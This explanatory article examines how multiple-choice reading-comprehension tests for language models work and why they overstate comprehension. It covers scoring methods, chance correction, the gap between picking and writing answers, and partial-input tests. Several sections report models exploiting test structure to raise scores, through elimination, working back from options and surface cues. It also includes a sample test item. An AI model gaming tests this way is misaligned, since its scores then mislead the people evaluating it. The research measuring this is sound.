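# Why multiple-choice tests are weak measures of machine reading comprehension, and what they can still show

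## How a multiple-choice reading test for machines works

In a test of machine reading comprehension, a system receives a passage of text and answers questions about it. Researchers use the share of correct answers to measure how well the system understood the passage. In a multiple-choice test, each question comes with a few candidate answers, and the system only has to pick one. Many of the best-known tests of language models use this format, for general knowledge as well as reading. Researchers disagree about how much comprehension a high score proves, and much of the disagreement is about how the tests work in practice.

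### The parts of an item

One unit of such a test, an item, consists of a passage, a question and its options. Here is a short one:

> Mina set out for her grandfather's house with a pot of soup. On the bridge the wind took her hat, so she put the pot down and ran after it. When she came back with the hat, the pot lay on its side and a dog was licking the boards. Mina turned round, walked home and began to peel carrots.
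>
> Why did Mina go home before she reached her grandfather's house?
>
> A. She had lost her hat.
>
> B. The soup was gone, and she wanted to make some more.
>
> C. She was afraid of the dog on the bridge.
>
> D. Her grandfather had already eaten.

The correct option, or key, is B. A reader has to infer from the overturned pot and the dog that the soup spilled, and then that the carrots are for a second pot, because the passage states neither. The other three options are distractors, which a test writer makes wrong but plausible. A and C reuse details from the passage, but Mina got her hat back and shows no sign of fear. D is a plausible reason, but nothing in the passage supports it.

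### Where the format came from

The usual starting point is MCTest, a collection of children's stories with questions. In *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) observed that researchers were evaluating techniques such as information extraction one at a time, without measuring progress towards the larger goal of a machine that understands text. Schools already measured understanding with multiple-choice reading tests. Unlike essays, these tests can be graded objectively, and a program can do the marking. The questions can still require reasoning about causes or what would have happened otherwise, or basic knowledge of the world.

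Crowd workers wrote 660 short stories for MCTest, each with four questions and four options per question. The stories were fiction, so that a system could not look up the answers elsewhere, and used a vocabulary of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. At least two of the four questions had to depend on more than one sentence. The wrong options had to contain words from the story, because if a question asks for the dog's name and only one of the four names appears in the story, that name must be correct. For the larger batch of 500 stories, a program enforced a stricter rule: if the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two wrong options had to appear there too. A combination of two simple word-matching methods still got about 58% of that batch's test questions right.

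Two thousand questions were too few for training large neural networks. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, took many more from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students aged 12 to 18. They collected 519,878 questions from three public websites and removed duplicate passages, items with pictures or tables, and questions without exactly four options. That left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages. Teachers wrote the questions to test comprehension, and some require choosing the best title or identifying the author's attitude, which earlier large datasets did not cover.

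The best system that Lai and colleagues tried on RACE scored 44.1%, and crowd workers scored 73.3%. Their paper also gives a human "ceiling" of 94.5%, which is the share of sampled questions that the researchers judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer, rather than a score anyone achieved.

Later tests kept the multiple-choice format but often dropped the passage. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) trace the format from MCTest through RACE to ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They say the format is popular because it is easy to grade automatically and because scores tend to track performance on other tasks well enough.

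Two other formats were also available. In span extraction, the system marks a stretch of words in the passage as its answer. In free response, it writes its own answer. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, compared twelve datasets across the three formats. Span questions are easy to produce in bulk, but the answer must appear in the passage word for word, and no stretch of the Mina story explains why she went home. It is also hard to list every acceptable span. For one question about the name of a flight, the dataset listed "93" but not "Flight 93". Free-response answers don't have to appear in the passage, but the automatic scores of the time mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which is a poor test of whether the answer is right.

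Multiple choice avoids both difficulties, but good distractors take considerable effort to write. It also left room for broader questions. In the samples that Sugawara and colleagues labelled by hand, about a third of the valid RACE questions required understanding the passage as a whole or notions such as "the author", compared with almost none of the span or free-response questions. The samples were small, with 30 questions from each half of a dataset.

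### Three ways to get a choice out of a system

A pupil shows their choice by circling a letter, but when a machine takes the test, the tester has to decide what counts as its choice. That decision can change the score substantially.

The early neural systems for RACE were trained classifiers. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias* (2021) sets out the usual procedure. The developers join the passage, the question and one option into a single text, and a neural network turns that text into one number. They repeat this for each option, and the option with the highest number is the system's answer. If S(B) is the number for option B, a function called softmax can turn the four numbers into probabilities:

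P(B) = exp(S(B)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)) + exp(S(C)) + exp(S(D))]

Training on tens of thousands of items adjusts the network to give the correct option a higher probability. With this method, *RoBERTa* (2019) reached 83.2% on RACE, up from 44.1% two years earlier. In this set-up, the network processes each option without the other three, and the program then compares the four scores. The network can only pick from the options it is given, so it could not answer a question without them. Trained scorers are still in use. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) builds one on top of an unchanged language model and divides the credit when several options tie for first place.

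A language model can take the test without any such training, because it already assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The tester supplies the passage and the question, adds "Answer:", and computes how probable each option is as the next stretch of text. An option's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given everything before it. In practice testers add logarithms instead of multiplying:

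log P(option) = Σ log P(token | passage, question, earlier tokens of the option)

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) calls this the cloze formulation and traces it to the evaluation of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

Every extra token lowers the sum, so the method favours short options. Suppose each word is one token, the key about the soup has 11 tokens and a sum of −16.5, and "Her grandfather had already eaten" has 5 tokens and a sum of −10. The model picks the option about the grandfather if the sums are compared directly. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens puts the key ahead, at −1.5 against −2.0. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists several such corrections, including division by the number of bytes, which does not depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens.

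Like length, wording can affect an option's score. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) points out that different wordings of a correct answer compete for the same probability. A model might give "The dog ate the soup" a high probability, which leaves less for option B. One remedy is to measure how much the question raises an option's probability by comparing the probability with and without the question.

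Testers can also list all four options with their letters in the prompt and compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. This removes the length problem, but the model must connect each letter with the option beside it, which small models often cannot do. The two methods can give very different scores. In published results that Gu and colleagues collected for Meta's Llama3-8B on the harder part of ARC, the model got 60.2% when testers scored the option texts and 78.6% when they scored the letters, with 25 worked examples in the prompt each time.

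The choice of setup can even change how models rank. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models under two commonly used setups that differed in this and several other respects. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

The third method is to read what the model writes. The tester gives the model the whole item, asks for a letter, and counts the letter it writes as its answer. This is the only option for many commercial models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, uses written answers for closed models because their probabilities are not accessible. Current models often write out a chain of reasoning first, so a person or program has to find the final choice in the reply.

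Finding the chosen answer in a model's reply can be difficult. In the tests for *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), fixed text patterns failed to find the choice in about half of the replies, and a second language model had to read those. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second model for every reply, instructs it not to solve the question itself, and adds separate outcomes for replies with no clear choice and replies with conflicting choices. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) takes the last explicit answer in the reasoning or, if there is none, the last letter that stands alone. If it finds neither, it treats the item as unusable. Readers can seldom tell from a percentage on a results page which rule was used.

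The option to which a model assigns the highest probability can differ from the one it gives in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in models trained to follow instructions and found that the first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the models' written answers. A later study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the written answers were more stable than the probabilities when researchers altered the items.

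*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probability readout can go badly wrong without anyone noticing. The prompt quoted a RACE item and asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, one model's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted item. The five permitted numbers together typically held about a millionth of a billionth of the probability. The scoring program rescaled their probabilities to total 100% and returned a forecast anyway. In a related test with three models, the forecasts ranked readers' success no better than chance.

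Scoring written answers is safer for models that people will use through text. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) explains one clear advantage of scoring probabilities instead, which is that they give usable results for a model partway through training, before it can reliably follow an instruction to choose.

### Chance level and chance correction

A system that picks at random gets one item in k right, where k is the number of options. This is the chance level, and with four options it is 25%. Raw accuracy therefore has a floor well above zero, and 40% on a four-option test is a weaker result than 40% on a test with ten. To make such results comparable, researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper earns 1:

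corrected score = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here A is the accuracy as a fraction. For the best system on RACE in 2017, A was 0.441 and k was 4, which gives (0.441 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25. Its 44% accuracy was about a quarter of the way from blind guessing to a perfect score.

The formula is derived for a system that can identify the right answer to a share s of the items and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is A = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the corrected score. Real systems may not behave this way. A system that could always rule out two wrong options out of four, and picked at random between the other two, would average 50% and get a corrected score of 0.33 without being able to identify the right answer to any item.

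Some school exams reach the same result by deducting marks for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, so the 2017 system would score 44.1 − 55.9/3, or about 25.5 points per hundred items.

*MuseBench* (2026) corrects each item separately when the number of options varies, then averages the results. It also keeps negative scores, which show that a system did worse than guessing. Qian and colleagues set negative scores to zero.

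The score expected from guessing rises when researchers try several prompts and report the best run. If ten people guess on a test of 20 four-option questions, they will average about 25%, but the best score among the ten will be about 40% on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends comparing the best run with the best score from the same number of random guessers, and gives examples of results that beat ordinary chance but not this stricter baseline.

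### The argument of 2020

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, focused mostly on a different fault in reading tests. They argued that test designers looked for questions that were hard for current systems and seldom considered what a reader should take away from a passage. They proposed that annotators first write a record of understanding, a list of what a reader should have grasped: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why people act as they do. For the Mina story, the record would include that the pot stood on the bridge while she chased her hat, and that she still wanted to bring her grandfather soup. Test writers would then write questions from each entry.

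Such questions can be free-response or multiple-choice, and Dunietz and colleagues discussed the multiple-choice format in section 4.1.3. They thought a multiple-choice test with this kind of coverage would improve on existing ones, and they ran a small pilot of it, but they did not think the format could demonstrate comprehension in the long run. They based this view on three claims against the format and one in its favour.

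1. Ranking is easier than answering. Questions do not normally come with candidate answers, and putting a few candidates in order is an easier job than those that reading systems should eventually do. Someone who wants to know why Mina went home has no list of four reasons to hand over.
2. Systems exploit surface features. They learn to use incidental features of the questions, and sometimes do well without the passage. For this the paper cites work by Kaushik and Lipton from 2018.
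3. Assumptions about human test-takers do not carry over to machines. When a person does well on a multiple-choice test, we can assume a good deal about what that person must have known or done to succeed. A machine with the same score gives no such assurance.
4. The tests still help in the short term. They are easy to grade, and in the paper's words they "offer some leverage for progress" while better formats remain hard to evaluate.

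## Why picking an answer is easier than producing one

Dunietz and colleagues' first claim, that ranking is easier than answering, is true for some questions but not all. Where it is true, the size of the advantage varies a great deal.

### Separating and generating

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference formally. Let A_Q be the set of all correct answers to a question Q, in every acceptable wording. For the question about Mina, that set includes "to make more soup", "because the soup had spilled" and many others. In free response, the system sees only Q and writes a response, which is correct if it belongs to A_Q. In multiple choice, the system sees Q, one member of A_Q and a few wrong answers, and must pick the correct one. It doesn't have to produce a correct answer itself, and it can use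 any difference between the options to tell the correct one from the wrong ones.

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of such tasks by asking whether a perfect solver for one could also do another. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any single proposed answer is correct, could answer any multiple-choice question by checking each option and returning the one that passes. Picking the correct option, or separating, is therefore never harder than verifying. A perfect separator could not replace the verifier, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right.

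It is less clear how writing an answer compares in difficulty with verifying or picking one. If a question has only one correct answer, a system that always writes it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. A system that can only verify answers might have to try an enormous number of strings to find the correct one. But the more correct answers there are, the easier it is to write one of them. Suppose the question is to name a river that flows into the Danube. Someone from Innsbruck can write "the Inn" and still not know which of the Tisza, the Oder, the Vistula and the Dniester does. For that person, the multiple-choice version is harder. So the 2020 claim is about the questions that tests usually contain, and only measurement can settle it.

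Chandak and colleagues measured how much answer options help Qwen models of several sizes, using competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. With the options, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to be near the maximum score on both tests. Without them, even the 32-billion-parameter models scored only about 60%.

Researchers also tried a format between multiple choice and writing an answer. The model saw one option at a time and said whether it was correct, and it got credit for a question only if it accepted the right answer and rejected every wrong one. On the hardest mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 50% this way, against about 52% when it wrote its own answers. This scoring is strict, since one mistake on any option loses the question, but the result still suggests that much of the ease of multiple choice comes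 from seeing the options side by side and knowing that exactly one is right.

### What the options give away

The most obvious advantage of multiple choice is that the correct answer is among the options. A reader of the Mina story has to work out what the carrots are for, but option B gives that reason, that she wanted to make more soup. A system that would never have made that inference may still recognise that it fits.

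The options also show how much detail the tester wants. "To cook" and a full account of the wind, the hat and the dog are both reasonable answers to the question about Mina. Chandak and colleagues found that questions written for multiple choice often depend on the options to show the level of detail required. From GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they kept only the 126 that were specific enough without options and had a single right answer. A system that loses a mark for giving the century when the tester wanted the year has not necessarily misread anything, so some of the difference between the formats comes from free-response questions that don't specify the answer they require.

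Elimination can raise a score a long way. Take a system that knows the answer to 40% of the items on a four-option test. On the rest it can rule out two options, perhaps because the passage contradicts them, and it picks at random between the other two. Its expected accuracy is

0.40 + 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.70

The model would score 40% on free-response questions, assuming it can write what it knows correctly. The usual correction for guessing lowers its multiple-choice score only from 70% to 60%.

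Finally, a system can work backwards from a candidate answer. Solving x³ − 4x = 15 takes some algebra, but anyone who can multiply can test 2, 3, 4 and 5 and find that 3 works. In a reading test, a system can similarly check each option against the passage for support. This still shows some comprehension, since the reader of the Mina story has to notice that nothing in it suggests fear of the dog. But it shows less than producing an answer would, because the options tell the reader what to look for.

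Models' written replies show some signs of this. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually start by solving the question as if there were no options. If the result matches none of them, the models try again or go through the options one at a time, which makes their replies longer than in free response. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder method. On problems that a model got badly wrong without options, it often computed the same wrong value when given options and then chose the nearest one. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its result was not on the list.

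### The Benchmark Illusion

Many comparisons between picking an answer and producing one use questions without a passage. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included the passage in both formats. The paper examined whether multiple-choice tests detect the damage caused by pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs less computing power to run. Its main experiments tested Qwen3-8B before and after half its weights were removed, using 200 questions per language from TyDiQA, a multilingual reading test.

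Each question appeared in three forms with the same passage. In the first, the model wrote a short answer. In the second, the model also wrote its answer, but the prompt listed the correct answer and three wrong ones. In the third, the model wrote nothing, and a program picked whichever of the four options had the highest log-probability. A written answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

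The second form is the most useful for testing the claim about ranking, because the model writes its answer just as it does in the first form, and the same rule grades it. Wen and colleagues varied what was on the list:

| Candidates shown with the question | Accuracy of the written answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors, without the key | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated candidates | 32.1% |
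| The key and three distractors | 75.8% |

The paper also reports a score of 46.9% for the unpruned model elsewhere, so the table probably describes that model. Its answers got worse when it was given a list of options without the correct answer. Seeing what an answer looks like therefore didn't help on balance, and the 29-point gain depended on the list including the correct answer.

Some of that gain may be a matter of wording. The grading rule checks for the same string that appears as the correct option, so a correct written answer in other words is marked wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427", which was correct. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which includes 1427 but was counted as an error. It then picked the right option in the multiple-choice form.

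To measure the effect of pruning, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in writing and by multiple choice. The pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Across languages, the share was 28% on TyDiQA and 32% on XQuAD, a second multilingual reading test. On TyDiQA, the share was higher for two models from other families, Mistral-7B-Instruct (39%) and Phi-3-mini (50%).

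The correct answer usually remained among the pruned model's likely outputs, even when the model no longer produced it. On questions where the model could pick the correct answer but not produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens. Accuracy with the usual single answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning. But when Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the model's probabilities, at least one was correct for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the accuracy loss in Arabic from 12.5 points to 1.0.

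A model picks the correct answer if it finds that answer more probable than the three other options, but it writes the correct answer only if that answer is more probable than everything else it might say. A small drop in the answer's probability can therefore stop the model from writing it without changing which option the model picks. Among the Qwen models, only those with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed this pattern clearly, because pruning made the smaller ones worse at picking too.

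The distractors were a weak point in the design. Wen and colleagues took them from the answers to other questions in the same language, so a question asking for a date could have a person's name among its options. As a check, they switched to the three answers spelled most like the correct one. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.0% for the intact model and from 86.8% to 82.1% for the pruned one. The share of questions whose answers the pruned model could pick but not write changed little, from 27.2% to 26.5%. But these harder distractors were still answers to other questions. A well-made exam, with distractors written to tempt a careless reader of the passage, like options A and C in the Mina item, might show a smaller gap between picking and writing.

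### When the options appear

If the options help, it should matter when a model first sees them. Raman and colleagues tested this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including RACE. In one format, the model saw the question and options, reasoned in writing, and then chose an option. In another, it saw only the question and reasoned its way to a written answer. In a third, it reasoned without the options, then saw them and had to reply at once with a single letter.

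Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the answer options while reasoning than when they were given no options. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. But when models could reason only before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores were still a good predictor of their scores without options.

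A raw gap of 30 points includes lucky guesses, so Raman and colleagues defined a measure that takes them out. Let A_FT be a model's free-response accuracy and A_MC its multiple-choice accuracy with k options. If the model picked blindly on every item it could not answer in free response, its multiple-choice accuracy would be A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k. Their measure, E for exploitation, is the accuracy above that level:

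E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k] = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

With four options, a multiple-choice accuracy of 0.80 and a free-response accuracy of 0.60, this gives

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

Blind guessing accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 10 come from some other help the options give. For the system that knew 40% of the answers and could always rule out two options, E is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, all of which comes from elimination.

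"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this quantity, because E also includes the help that options give by showing how detailed an answer should be, and any correct free responses that the grader rejected. E also has a maximum of (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, reached when a model's multiple-choice score is perfect, and this maximum shrinks as the model's free responses improve. OpenAI's o3 got 77% in free response, so with four options its E could not have exceeded about 0.17, however much it used them. A low E for a strong model is therefore poor evidence that it ignores the options.

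Raman and colleagues investigated how models score higher with answer options than without them. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without, it had chosen the option closest to its own result in only about 23% of cases. They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". In a quarter of four-option questions, the replaced option was the correct answer. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion parameters detected that the correct answer was missing in 58% of these cases. A model that had worked out the answer should have detected this in the other 42% too.

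These results are less certain for reading than for mathematics. The comparison covered only questions whose answers a program could check, which favours numbers and formulas over the sentences that answer most reading questions. The program also marked a number wrong if the model gave extra digits that were incorrect.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, delayed showing the answer options in a different setting. They tested agents, systems in which a model answers a question about a video by searching it step by step with software tools. Each agent first searched the video and answered without options. The researchers then restored the saved record of that search, showed the options and asked the agent to choose one without looking at the video again.

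Three agents took six video tests in which they saw the answer options only at the last step. In all 18 combinations, the score was within 3.4 points of normal multiple choice, where the agent sees the options from the start. For one agent, showing the options late closed between 79% and 100% of the gap between free response and normal multiple choice. On LVBench, a test with long videos, that agent scored 82.3% with options from the start, 79.2% with options at the last step, and 58.7% or 53.3% when it wrote its own answers, depending on which of two models graded them.

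This seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that showing the options late removed most of the advantage. The results probably differ because their non-reasoning models had to answer immediately with a single letter, while the video agents still had all their evidence and, as Piercy and colleagues point out, could reason about the options before choosing. The two studies suggest that options help little with finding evidence but a lot with turning it into an answer, provided the model can weigh the options against that evidence.

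A reading test must therefore hide the options until the model has finished with the passage and prevent it from reasoning again once they appear. The second condition is hard to meet with reasoning models, because most cannot answer without reasoning first. Raman and colleagues met it with the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off, and found that these models gained more from the options than any non-reasoning model did.

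### The same question asked both ways

Average scores don't show whether a model could also have written correct answers to the questions it gets right in multiple choice. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,080 questions about long recordings in both multiple-choice and written form. This is a listening test, but the recording serves the same purpose as a reading passage. Other language models graded the written answers against a list of points, giving supporting details half the weight of essential points.

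Five commercial models averaged 68.6% on multiple choice and 47.6% when they had to write their answers. Written answers averaged 53.8% on items where the model had picked the right option and 34.1% on items where it had not. If one item is drawn at random from each group, the item from the first group has a 65% chance of having the better written answer, counting a tie as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A correct choice was therefore fairly weak evidence that the model could answer the question.

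Huang and colleagues then counted a written score of at least 0.8 as a pass and a score of at most 0.2 as a failure, and set aside the 39% of cases in between:

| | Written answer passed | Written answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option | 6% | 15% |

Among these clear cases, nearly half of the correct choices were paired with a failed written answer. To get full marks, written answers had to include more than the options contained, which lowers their average score. This is less likely to explain the outright failures, since a score of 0.2 or less generally means the answer also missed the essential point.

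The formats differed most on questions about when something happened, where written scores were 53% of multiple-choice scores. One question asked when the first customer testimonial began, with the options 08:24, 09:10, 08:12 and 06:42. All five models chose 08:12, which was right. Without options they wrote 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28. The option nearest to each of these times is wrong, so none of the models could have reached the right answer by choosing the option closest to its own estimate. Perhaps they worked backwards, checking each option against the recording. They may also have picked up a clue from the four options.

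Scores on counting questions, however, were low in both formats, and the options hardly helped. All five models also answered one item correctly in writing, but four of them then chose a distractor in the multiple-choice version.

### Different baselines and graders

A sceptic can object that comparisons like these are unfair to free response. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test but nothing on a written one. Written answers also need a grader, which may reject good ones, while a program can mark multiple-choice answers with few errors. The sceptic would therefore attribute much of the gap to scoring. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models lost 31.3 points on average when 2,576 medical questions came without options, and that the drop was statistically significant for every model. That significance does not answer the objection, because guessing and strict grading could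 also have produced significant drops.

Guessing is easier to deal with because E removes it. The table below applies the formula to published results, assuming four options throughout. Some figures come from *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions about long stretches of program code, roughly 32,000 tokens in these rows. Another language model graded the written answers.

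| Material and system | With options | Without options | Raw gap (points) | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, Qwen3-8B (Wen and colleagues) | 75.8% | 46.9% | 28.9 | 16 |
| Python code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Maharaj and colleagues) | 80.5% | 42.5% | 38.0 | 24 |
| Java code, Qwen2.5-72B (Maharaj and colleagues) | 83.3% | 78.1% | 5.2 | 0 |
| Long videos, one agent (Piercy and colleagues) | 82.3% | 58.7% | 23.6 | 13 |
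| Calculations, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Ran and colleagues) | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 23 |

Guessing accounts for less than half of the gap in four of the five rows, and for all of it in the Java row.

The grader is a more serious problem. Piercy and colleagues had two language models grade the same written answers, and the resulting accuracies differed by up to 11.9 points. The pass mark mattered even more. The average gap between the formats ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points depending on where they set it, so a single figure for the gap in such a study largely reflects a choice about grading. But a gap remained even at the most lenient setting. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found one when it compared multiple-choice scores on news questions with written-answer scores from the most favourable of three graders. The difference was about 11 points for the strongest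 models and 21 for the weakest, without correcting for guessing.

Ran and colleagues avoided judgement in grading by using 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science. The model either picked a letter from a list of options or, when given no options, wrote a short program to compute the answer, which counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. Multiple-choice scores were initially 30 to 45 points higher. After the researchers corrected those scores for guessing and widened the tolerance to 20%, gaps of 20 to 39 points remained. They then removed problems with faulty answer keys, which had lowered the scores for computed answers more than the multiple-choice scores, and the gaps fell to 12 to 27 points.

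Ran and colleagues accept that the added difficulty of writing a program may explain part of the gap for the weakest models. On a separate set of problems, they found that models that can program scored within about three points whether they answered with code or in ordinary prose. Calculation is very different from reading a story, and it gives models unusual scope to pick the option with the nearest value. Even so, the study shows that a sizeable gap can remain when guessing, strict marking and faulty answer keys are ruled out as causes.

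In another adjustment for unequal baselines, Wen and colleagues divided the accuracy each format lost to pruning by the accuracy it could have lost. The result was 0.21 for written answers without a list, 0.10 for written answers with the key on a list, and 0.05 for multiple choice, so the order stayed the same.

None of these corrections gives a standard amount to subtract from a multiple-choice score. Maharaj and colleagues used the same procedure on each of their sets of code questions, but the raw gap was about 5 points for one model on Java and 62 for another on the longest passages of COBOL, an old business programming language.

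## Answering with little or none of the passage

Someone who sees only the question and options of the Mina item can still do better than chance. Few people give up a visit over a lost hat, so option A is unlikely, and a guess among the other three succeeds a third of the time instead of a quarter. Dunietz and colleagues claimed in 2020 that machines also exploit such clues, and sometimes do well on reading tests without the passage. Many experiments support this claim. It is harder to show that a machine answers this way when it has the passage.

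### What a partial-input test can establish

In a partial-input test, researchers withhold part of every item and see how much accuracy survives. To find out how far a multiple-choice reading test depends on its passages, they:

1. run a system on the complete items and record its accuracy;
2. delete the passages, which leaves each question with its options;
3. run a system on what remains;
4. compare the new accuracy with the old one and with the chance level.

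Step 3 can use the system from step 1 or a new one trained on items without passages. A system that has always had a passage may do badly without one because the input looks unfamiliar. A system trained without passages has practiced answering that way, so its score is closer to the highest possible without the passage. With language models, testers leave the passage out of the prompt.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) set out the logic formally in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. Let f be a system, x an item, y its correct answer, and σ(x) the same item with something removed. If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then the item can be solved without whatever σ removed, and one successful system is enough to show this. If f(σ(x)) is wrong, the item may still be solvable without it, because a different system might have succeeded. Any single success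 may be a lucky guess, though, so the argument is stronger when a system scores well above chance on a whole test altered in this way.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows how a shortcut can escape detection in a task where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers planted a code word in each sentence. For example, the first sentence might contain A, B or C and the second X, Y or Z. If AX, BY and CZ mean "implies", AY, BZ and CX mean "contradicts", and the other three pairs mean "neither", then one code word alone leaves all three answers equally likely. A system that sees only one sentence therefore stays at chance, while a system that sees both can get a perfect score from the code words without understanding either sentence.

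Word overlap between an option and the passage can also be a cue to the answer. Detecting it requires both texts, so a test that withholds the passage will miss it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, therefore warns that a near-chance score on partial input does not guarantee that the data is free of cues.

A high passage-free score is also easy to overinterpret. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that it shows a cue exists, which models may or may not use. Someone who knows the capital of France may still look it up in a passage when given one. To test whether a system relies on the cue, researchers need items on which the shortcut and the passage lead to different answers. For example, they can rewrite a passage so that another option becomes correct and see whether the system changes its choice. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with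 Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing this kind of check in 2022, for systems that might be ignoring one of two sentences.

### Kaushik and Lipton's experiments

Dunietz and colleagues relied on *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) for the claim that systems can answer questions without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton complained that papers introducing reading tests often failed to report how well a system could do while ignoring the question or the passage, so they made corrupted copies of several popular tests. In one version, they assigned questions to passages at random but kept each passage with its original answer. In another, they randomized the passages. Where a system had to pick its answer from the passage, they wrote gibberish with the candidate answers scattered through it. They then ran the same neural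 networks on the intact and corrupted tests.

Most of the tests were fill-in-the-blank. In the Children's Book Test, the system reads 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and fills a gap in the 21st from ten candidates. Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies another article about the same events. It offers 3.5 candidate names on average. The CNN test removes a name from a summary sentence and replaces all names in the article with codes. In SQuAD, the system answers a question by selecting a span of text from the passage.

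| Test | Intact | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (word-overlap score) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

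The rows for verbs and prepositions come from a weaker type of network than the other rows, and that network did slightly better without the story than with it. This isn't very surprising, since the rest of a sentence usually reveals a lot about a missing preposition. The story helped with names and nouns, but a system without it still got half of those items right, where guessing would get 10%.

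Kaushik and Lipton also gave a network only the last of the 20 sentences. Accuracy on names was 22.8%, compared with 22.6% with all 20, and accuracy on prepositions rose from 34.1% to 37.9%. Accuracy on common nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%, so the earlier sentences did help with those.

CNN and SQuAD came out well, and Kaushik and Lipton praised them as carefully designed. They suggested that CNN's coded names stopped systems from using what they had learned about particular people. The praise for SQuAD looks premature. A system that must copy its answer out of the passage has almost no chance when the passage is gibberish, so the score of 4 mainly reflects the format. Sugawara and colleagues later replaced every word in SQuAD's passages and questions with a code that gave only its part of speech and a number to tell words apart. The neural network BERT, trained on the coded text, still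 scored 61.2, against 91.5 on the original. It could find many answers by matching patterns of codes, with no information about what the words meant.

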